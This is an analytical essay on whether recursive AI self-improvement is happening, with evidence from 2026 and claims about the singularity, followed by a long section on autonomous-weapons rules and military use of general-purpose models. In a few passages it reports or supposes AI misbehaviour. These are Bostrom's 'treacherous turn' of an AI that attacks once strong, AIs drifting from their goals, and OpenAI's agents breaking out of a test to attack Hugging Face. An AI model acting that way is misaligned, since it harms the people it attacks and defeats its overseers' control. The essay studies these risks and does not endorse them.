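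Experiments are slow as well as expensive. Suppose researchers spend 80% of a project's time thinking and programming, and 20% waiting for training runs to finish. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, a speedup of about 3.6. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the speedup would be only five. A clever enough researcher might exceed that limit by choosing smaller or better experiments that reduce the waiting, but it would be hard to predict what a huge neural network will do without training it.

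### The complexity brake and Thorstad's objections

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made an early case for slow progress. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more elaborate their theories become. They expected this "complexity brake" to slow progress in understanding intelligence, even if computers keep getting faster.

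Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* that Allen had overestimated the complexity of the brain, which repeats the same structures many times. He also argued that software, like hardware, improves exponentially. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times as fast. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

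The example is impressive, but the problem had a precise definition and an answer that anyone could check, and one success doesn't show that software in general improves at that rate. Allen and Greaves were mainly talking about understanding the brain, and companies have since built language models without that understanding. The complexity brake might still apply to AI research itself, since the easier ways of improving a language model will presumably run out one day.

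Goertzel thought that sceptics like Allen missed how often science proceeds by breakthroughs. Kurzweil often describes an exponential curve as a series of S-curves, where each technology improves quickly and then levels off just as another takes over. This describes the history of computing well, but it doesn't guarantee that a new technology will always be ready in time, as the third premise roughly requires.

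The philosopher David Thorstad gave a more thorough criticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that the hypothesis requires AI's abilities to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that this is an extraordinary claim for which its supporters have provided little evidence. He cited the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, the bottlenecks that remain when only some parts of a process speed up, and the physical limits on computing.

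He also pointed out that large increases in resources often produce modest increases in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has tended to add about the same number of rating points, so exponential growth in computing gives only linear growth in ratings.

This last argument depends on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one, and an 800-point advantage means a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Neither ratings nor odds are the natural scale for intelligence. The right measure for the growth model is how much sooner the next AI arrives, which a chess rating doesn't indicate.

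Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Good and Chalmers gave reasons why a better AI could design a still better one, but almost none for thinking that the exponent is above 1. Thorstad's evidence doesn't settle the exponent either, because it comes from fields where the researchers were humans, who could not be copied. Better evidence would have to come from AI doing AI research.

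### Goertzel on Bostrom and Yudkowsky

A rapid explosion worries people mainly because of what the resulting machines might do. Goertzel is an interesting judge of this, since he largely agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about the speed and disagrees about the danger. He reduced their position to six claims:

| Claim | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| The known laws of physics probably allow superintelligence | Agrees |
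| Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it | Agrees |
| People will usually find it very hard to predict the course such a machine takes | Agrees |
| An AI that can modify itself freely will probably abandon its original goals | Agrees |
| It will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values | Partly agrees |
| This would quite likely end the human race | Mostly disagrees |

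Goertzel's main complaint was that Bostrom repeatedly treated possible outcomes as probable ones. He said that Bostrom's chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" shows only that doom can't be ruled out. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also tended to argue that most possible minds would not care about people. Goertzel replied that engineers will build, teach and talk to an AI rather than pick a mind at random, and that its descendants will develop from that starting point.

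That is a fair point about the first human-level AI, but it is hard to reconcile with two of Goertzel's other views. He agrees that an AI free to modify itself will probably drift from its original goals. He also argues that, if powerful AIs compete, the winners will be those willing to create successors very different from themselves. In both cases, a careful upbringing would matter less with each generation, and a fast intelligence explosion would produce many generations in a short time.

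Goertzel is right that Bostrom gave no good estimate of the probability of disaster, but Goertzel didn't give one either, saying only that the odds of AI killing everyone are "not that high". Bostrom had anticipated this sort of answer. He thought even a 1% chance that human-level AI is near would justify a lot of attention to the risk.

The speed of the step from human-level AI to superintelligence also affects what people could do about the danger. Bostrom worried about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel suggested studying less capable AIs to see when they behave this way. Researchers can keep testing as the systems improve if the step takes ten years, but if it takes days, as in Bostrom's fastest scenarios, they will have to rely on what they had already learned.

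### AI research by AI in 2026

By 2026 researchers had some direct evidence about the feedback from better AI to faster AI research. Most of it comes from the companies themselves. The main independent study is by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who gave AI agents unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | About 80% in May | Anthropic |
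| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October | OpenAI |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve | 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025 | METR, for Anthropic, partly from confidential data |
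| Quality of research papers by AI agents | The original researchers rejected both results | Kirgis and colleagues |

The share of code is the least informative of these figures, because the studies of software companies showed that much more code can lead to only slightly more finished software. Anthropic's figure for research that Claude "leads" is more relevant, but "leads" still means working under human supervision. Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace, even though the share of research Claude led had risen more than 25-fold in six months.

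METR's assessment, published in November, is better evidence because it covers results as well as activity. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR spent 11 weeks on interviews, confidential research and data about unreleased models. It was confident that Anthropic had not sped up only by using more computing in training. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was uncertain. If we apply that share to the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it had been.

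There are reasons to be cautious about METR's assessment. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned it and justified the redactions by saying the evidence might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors would presumably like a product that improves itself. METR may still be right, but outsiders can't check.

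Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show that p is above 1. Such an exponent would produce a lasting acceleration, but a one-off improvement could produce the same figure. When a company first gives its engineers useful coding agents, its pace rises and then stays at the new level unless better agents raise it again. To tell the two apart, METR would have to find a second and third acceleration, each due to the AI that the previous one produced, without a matching rise in staff or chips. METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow progress over the next year. It also said that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training.

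OpenAI's figures suggest that people are still often needed to launch training runs and to write code for running finished models. In September the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a more detailed report from November. OpenAI's agents completed without help 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the agents' improvement since March might reflect a change in which tasks its researchers delegated.

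OpenAI also asked its staff where the main ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who handled pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people.

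People's ideas might be the bottleneck that holds p down. The average OpenAI researcher ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May, but some complained that the agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop". If a person has to choose every promising idea, each additional agent will help less. One researcher, who sees the systems every day, had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long, though this is only an opinion.

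Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division. Their agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering for two research questions, but the scientists who had worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers. A second attempt at one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models might do better. But the judges had no product to sell, and they assessed whole pieces of research rather than the short tasks involved.

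Another study comes closer to literal self-improvement. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a freely available model change its own weights, the numbers in its neural network. The model had practice problems in mathematics and could test itself up to 20 times before submitting a change or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three changes. The best raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the smallest had no statistically significant effect. Three smaller models either changed nothing or broke themselves.

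But each session began with the original model, so the gains did not build on one another. The experiment therefore involved self-modification but not recursion. To test the third premise, the researchers would have to start each session with the improved model and see whether it found the next improvement more easily.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveyed many such systems and reached a similar conclusion. Some can keep useful changes, and a few, in limited settings, have become better at producing further changes. Wen found no study that established unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. One of the main obstacles is the quality of feedback, since a system that can't tell good changes from bad ones may accumulate mistakes as easily as improvements.

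Some leading researchers still think that this could change quickly. More than 20 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the subject in September 2026. They tentatively extrapolated that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects lasting months. People from competing companies and their critics rarely agree on something like this, which makes the possibility hard to dismiss. But the extrapolations concern how long a project AI can manage, and a system could manage a long project without making the next system much easier to build.

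### Claims that the singularity has begun

Several executives have said that the singularity is already here. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he also described progress as an exponential curve with no single tipping point. In 2025, he had written that "the takeoff has started".

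Whether Altman is right depends on what he means by the singularity. ABC News describes it as the point at which AI can improve itself. If that only requires AI to help with its own development, he is right, but engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Altman describes progress as a steady exponential curve, which has p equal to 1 in the growth model and so is not an explosion.

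In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus went through other definitions and found that none applied. Machines do not surpass experts at everything, which Good's definition requires. People have not merged with AI in the way Kurzweil expects, and they can still switch it off. Marcus did not accept that summer's attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a counterexample, because a person had started the test and OpenAI had left out its usual safeguards. His conclusion seems right, but his evidence about control is weaker than he suggests, because the agents did break out of the test and being able to switch a system off only helps if somebody notices in time.

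Elon Musk made a stronger claim on November 22, writing "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," according to the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He named no model and offered no evidence in the post, but he was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had announced his and Claude's proof of the hypothesis.

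The proof appears sound. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers confirmed that the code stated the right theorem and several independent programs checked the proof.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge said he had steered the research towards a promising approach. But Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to find a proof, so if Claude deserves a large share of the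 credit, its work on the problem went beyond what any person had managed before.

NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun's reply that we supposedly have superintelligence but still don't have level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Musk's companies have billions of hours of data, and that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users answered that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis are carrying paying customers.

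Both replies have some merit, and LeCun's example was not ideal. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers practically every field but does not list driving. Someone who thinks of intelligence as purely mental could reasonably leave out cars and robots. But Musk's claim fails even without them. Even a brilliant proof shows superhuman ability in only one field, and the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed at most freelance projects, nearly all of which could be done at a desk.

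Mathematics is also unusually well suited to rapid AI progress, because computers can check the answers. Progress there could keep accelerating well after the need for chips and experiments had begun to slow AI research.

Bostrom is more cautious than Musk and less dismissive than LeCun. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller notices nothing special when crossing the point of no return. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but says that current systems can't keep learning as they work, so using one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

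Forgetting earlier work is a serious weakness in an employee, but it may matter less for an intelligence explosion. Good's argument is about one machine designing the next. The next model can train on records of what the last one did, so it could be better informed even if the last one remembered none of it.

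## How rules on autonomous weapons treat narrow and general AI

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have been discussing weapons that choose their own targets. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, such as mines and blinding lasers. Early in the talks, they were advised that they could leave general AI and superintelligence aside. Some of that advice is now outdated, but the rules they have drafted depend little on it.

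### What delegates heard in 2017 and 2018

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* is a primer that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote for delegates in 2018. It classed all existing AI as narrow, meaning that its intelligence did not extend beyond a single task or domain of knowledge. Even AlphaZero was narrow, because it had to learn each game separately. The primer also treated superintelligence as no near-term danger.

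The first statement was right in 2018 but is wrong now, because language models can do many different tasks, whether or not any of them counts as AGI. The statement about superintelligence is harder to judge. No system yet meets Bostrom's definition, but some leading researchers think AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, and a weapons treaty has to last well beyond then. A delegate who heard the same reassurance today should ask for the reasons behind it.

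The primer's distinction between intelligence and autonomy has held up better. UNIDIR pointed out that intelligent systems do not spontaneously become more autonomous, because people choose how much freedom to give them. This is still mostly true, though the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted with more freedom than anyone had given them.

General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had dismissed general AI more bluntly in April 2017. According to the defence news site C4ISRNET, he described narrow AI as teaching a machine a specific task, and general AI as the T-1000, the shape-shifting robot assassin in *Terminator 2*. He took general AI to mean a self-aware machine that believes it knows right from wrong.

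This description mixes breadth of ability with consciousness and moral judgement. C4ISRNET also reported that the military was not interested in general AI. The military is still not interested in a machine like the T-1000 from Terminator 2, but armed forces now run general-purpose models on their own networks.

Selva's concern about narrow AI is still relevant. He thought the main issue was whether someone would build it into a weapon that could kill without human intervention. His example was algorithms that would target every man who, like him, had grey hair and a flat-top haircut. A fairly simple image-recognition program could do that. Selva preferred to use narrow AI to help people make decisions. He favoured some kind of international convention on military AI but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

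### Defining a weapon by what it does

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and substantially revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition doesn't mention intelligence or learning.

The CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) took a similar approach. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, describes such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. Otherwise a government could enter "any tank in this valley" and argue that a human had chosen the target. A weapon also counts if it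 can be used only to damage equipment, even though the official name includes "lethal".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also defines these weapons by function. Once a person activates the weapon, it applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator therefore may not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike.

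A weapon can meet these definitions without AI. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, is a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into its target. It homes in on radar signals, which requires no AI in the modern sense. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, report the complaint that the American definition is so broad that it might cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The CCW experts' draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later, so its definition may end up narrower.

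### Defining a weapon by its abilities

China proposed a very different definition in a position paper for the CCW in April 2018. It listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
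- It learns by interacting with its environment, and expands its functions and abilities beyond human expectations.

The last item comes close to requiring general AI. A weapon that acquires functions nobody expected has gone beyond the task its makers built it for, which a narrow system by definition can't do.

Critics argue that this definition exempts every weapon now in use. A typical loitering munition with image recognition uses a neural network that its makers trained before launch. It doesn't acquire new functions in flight, and its owner would normally want some means of calling it off. It therefore fails at least two of the five conditions, even if it chooses and kills its target without human help. Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't name China, but they object to an influential definition of the same kind. They say such thresholds exclude most systems that armed forces have deployed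 or will have soon, and so prevent oversight of them.

The fourth condition would also limit a ban to weapons that kill indiscriminately. Such a ban would add very little, because the laws of war already prohibit weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. China said in the same month that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. With a definition this narrow, that ban would have required China to give up almost nothing.

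There is still a reasonable case for a high threshold. Warships and air-defence batteries have long had automatic modes for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for a person to respond. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) cites the American Aegis system and Israel's Iron Dome as examples of weapons that can engage targets autonomously but have a low level of intelligence. The states that own these systems will not give them up, and it isn't clear that civilians would be safer if they did. A definition that includes them could prevent any treaty in a forum where every state has to agree.

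The condition about learning is also about a real danger. If a weapon changes its behaviour after testing, the tests no longer show what it will do. But a rule can address this without including it in the definition. The December draft calls on states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including by learning in real time. This provision applies to a weapon with one dangerous ability as well as to one with all five of China's characteristics.

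In 2022 China made its position easier to defend by using the five characteristics to define only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, rather than all autonomous weapons. It described others that stay under human control as acceptable if they comply with the laws of war. But almost everything in use would still fall into the acceptable group, so the strength of any treaty would depend on the rules for that group.

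The same Chinese association's paper quotes Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, who advised that discussion of AI's effect on international relations should keep to known technologies rather than possible future ones. China's 2018 definition, however, mostly concerned possible future technologies.

### Narrow or general, alone or with approval

The table compares the two distinctions, and its verdicts follow the definitions based on what a system does. An image classifier is a neural network trained on labelled pictures to recognise objects such as trucks and tanks.

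| | Attacks without further approval | A person approves each attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow AI** | A loitering munition finds vehicles with an image classifier and strikes them: autonomous weapon | An image classifier marks vehicles for an analyst to check: not an autonomous weapon |
| **General AI** | A general-purpose model selects targets and fires at them: autonomous weapon | A language model proposes targets to a commander: not an autonomous weapon |

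Whether the rules for autonomous weapons cover a system depends on whether a person approves each strike, not on how general its AI is. A loitering munition that can only recognise vehicles falls under the rules if it attacks without that approval. A language model that reads intelligence reports, compares possible targets and drafts the order to attack is far more general, but it falls outside them if a person approves each strike. It is then a decision-support system, software whose proposals a person accepts or rejects.

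It makes sense to draw the line at human approval because the laws of war impose duties on people and states, and a machine can't stand trial. A commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and someone who approves each attack has at least had the chance to make that judgement.

A human's chance to reject a target may provide little control in practice. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that such systems were only tools for its analysts. If the report is right, Lavender was a narrow system whose targets humans approved with very little scrutiny.

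Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that people often defer to a machine's faulty recommendations, especially when they are short of time or unsure whether they have the authority to intervene. Their evidence includes two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in which people trusted an AI's advice about whether to kill too much. A language model may make this worse, because its proposals come with fluent reasons.

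The boundary between the columns is also not firm. Some loitering munitions can require human approval to attack on one mission and attack without it on the next. The December draft probably covers them in both cases, since it applies to a weapon that *can* attack without intervention. It would also cover a language model whose proposals went straight to a missile launcher, because the model and the launcher would then form one integrated system. The draft is less clear about an officer who approves a list of 100 targets in the morning and leaves drones to find them in the afternoon. It doesn't say how specific his approval has to be to count as selecting the targets rather than only setting their parameters.

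### Two technical criteria

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think oversight should depend on how a system behaves, not on whether anyone calls it "autonomous" or a "general intelligence". They propose extra scrutiny for any military system that meets two criteria. First, it needs AI methods such as neural networks to work, which bring their own risks, such as misidentifying targets or performing badly in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, at least one of its AI-based abilities contributes with some autonomy to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises the system.

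The following table is an application of the three approaches to five systems.

| System | Autonomous weapon by function | Has all five of China's 2018 characteristics | Extra scrutiny under the two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, which homes in on radar | Yes | No | No |
| Loitering munition with an image classifier | Yes | No | Yes |
| Image classifier that marks targets for approval | No | No | Yes |
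| Language model that proposes targets for approval | No | No | Yes |
| Language model that orders spare parts | No | No | No |

The systems that meet the criteria are the ones whose mistakes are hardest to foresee. A Harpy may hit the wrong radar, but engineers understand its simple tracking well enough to predict when that might happen. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that a neural network trained to identify targets in forests could misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that nobody would notice until the network was used in combat.

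However, their second criterion could cover too much. If an army uses a language model to translate intercepted messages, and one translation later helps an officer choose a target, the model has arguably contributed to a decision about lethal force. The same could be said of a neural network that forecasts the weather for the pilots. Regulators would need to say how direct the contribution must be. The breadth is easier to accept because the criteria lead to closer scrutiny rather than a ban, but armed forces are short of the time and skilled people that scrutiny requires.

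Simmons-Edler and colleagues also make five proposals, including a ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and a ban or tight restrictions on its use for nuclear advice. They would also ban "AI generals", systems that issue battlefield commands to human soldiers. The ban on AI generals matters most for general AI, because directing a battle takes a wide range of abilities. It would also fill a gap in the definitions by function, since an AI general does not have to fire a weapon itself.

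Another proposal is a voluntary consortium of states that would set international standards for testing. Its members would agree on benchmarks, limit how far performance may fall in unfamiliar conditions, and keep records of failures. Each government would test its own systems, so it wouldn't have to reveal their secrets. The consortium could revise its standards as the technology changed, which is difficult with a treaty. But the states with the most to hide could decline to join, or join and test leniently.

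The last two proposals would protect civilian researchers. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a data centre that runs both a chatbot for schoolchildren and a targeting model for an army. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to settle the question by treaty or agreed norms, and universities and companies to publish their own rules for separating civilian and military research.

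### Legal reviews of new weapons

Many countries already have a duty to review new weapons, whatever the CCW decides. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Only a minority of states are known to review new weapons regularly.

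A review works best when the weapon has a fixed function. The reviewers learn what the weapon is for, look at test results, and judge whether soldiers can use it lawfully in the expected conditions. A bomb of a given design, for example, will have the same blast radius next year.

A single accuracy figure isn't enough to assess an image classifier. Suppose a loitering munition recognises 95% of tanks, mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and attacks everything it classifies as a tank.

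| Place | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 90 | 10 | 85.5 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Edge of a city | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |

The munition is the same in both places, but near the city about two thirds of its attacks would hit civilian vehicles. A reviewer could approve it only for use in certain surroundings. This is why the GGE on LAWS draft calls for states to limit the attacks a weapon may make on its own by target type, duration, area and number.

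The results also hold only for the version that the reviewers tested. To be 95% confident that a classifier is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a mistake, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. If engineers then retrain the network on new pictures, its behaviour may change in ways they didn't intend. Strictly speaking, the testers should then begin again, though an army in a fast-moving war might want a new version every week.

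The December draft calls for a further review after any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Directive 3000.09 has a similar requirement for substantial changes, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that it neither defines "substantial" nor specifies how often to re-examine a model that keeps learning. The draft's "significant" is also undefined. One solution would be to run a fixed set of trials after every change, however small, and hold a full review if the results moved by more than an agreed amount.

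General AI is even harder to review. Reviewers can list the situations in which a munition has to tell a tank from a bus, but not everything that officers might ask a language model to do. Some lawyers also doubt that Article 36 covers targeting software, because the software may not count as a "weapon, means or method of warfare".

The CCW text affects general AI through a condition on use rather than through its definition. The December draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. The definition would cover a weapon that ran on a general-purpose model in the same way as any other weapon, but the condition on use would probably be much harder to meet for such a weapon than for a munition that only recognises vehicles.

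### The talks in 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of September 4. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a meeting the following week, records the chair's summary. The group had met formally for 30 days over three years. It had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons intended to "withstand the test of time", a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

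According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions of the agreement. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The last four matter most for weapons that use large neural networks, because such networks tend to lack these qualities. In the same transcript, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

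The report was not binding, and the states left the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November, to decide what to do with it. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. They wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. In an October 29 vote in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 countries backed a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument.

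The conference ended early on November 21 with less than that. According to Anews, states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

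Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) nevertheless describes the outcome as the opening of formal negotiations, which seems too strong.

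About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaama Press in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the plan. The vote of 163 countries in New York did little to change this, partly because at least 35 of them are not parties to the CCW.

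The states that resisted gave different reasons. Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, published in The Straits Times, that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington had wanted flexibility about how people exercise judgement over a weapon. At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said that existing law fully applied, that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Turkey, responding to the experts' report, said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. China was less definite and asked only for a mandate that everybody could accept.

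Russia argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. A machine doesn't panic or seek revenge, and a good classifier might identify a tank more reliably than an exhausted soldier does. This is a reason to test weapons and allow those that do well. A binding treaty could require that, so the possible reduction in harm isn't a reason to let each state set its own test.

If the new instrument follows the experts' report, it will still leave out the language model that proposes targets for approval. In a working paper (2026) for the expert group's final session, the ICRC proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, which would rule out Selva's flat-top detector. The other would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude a civilian lorry carrying ammunition. Both would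 make the rules much stricter for autonomous weapons of any kind, but neither would extend them to decision-support systems.

The delay matters more for the testing standards than for the definition. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in the two years the experts have been given. Testing standards are therefore more likely than the definition to be out of date before they are signed. A definition by function will still apply to whatever weapons exist by then, because it doesn't depend on how capable they are.

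States that want binding rules could also negotiate outside the CCW, where no single country could block them, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Russia's delegate warned in September that taking autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of the earlier treaties and would probably stay out of a new one, so it would mainly bind countries that already wanted it. But the mine ban had some influence beyond its members, since the United States never signed it and still used almost no anti-personnel mines for many years.

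## What changes for regulators when armed forces use general-purpose models

The most widely used AI in the American armed forces consists of general-purpose models much like the ones civilians use to write letters and computer programs. These models are not part of any weapon, so the rules on autonomous weapons that diplomats are discussing in Geneva would not cover them.

In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, launched the AI platform GenAI.mil. According to The Blaze's *'America's next Manifest Destiny'* (2025), it started with Google's Gemini and was open to everyone who works for the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT on August 31. By late September an official claimed more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than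 2 million users in one week*. The Pentagon also made agreements with AI companies in May 2026 to run their models on its classified networks, where staff handle secret plans and intelligence.

### The military case for general models

Much of what armed forces do with general-purpose models is ordinary office work. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 140 people. But Michael was giving an example, and nobody has shown that the typical report takes 200 hours or that the AI drafts are as good.

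Other uses are closer to operations. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an AI agent that a team built in a tent at Fort Campbell, alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The team's leader said another agent cut the time for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

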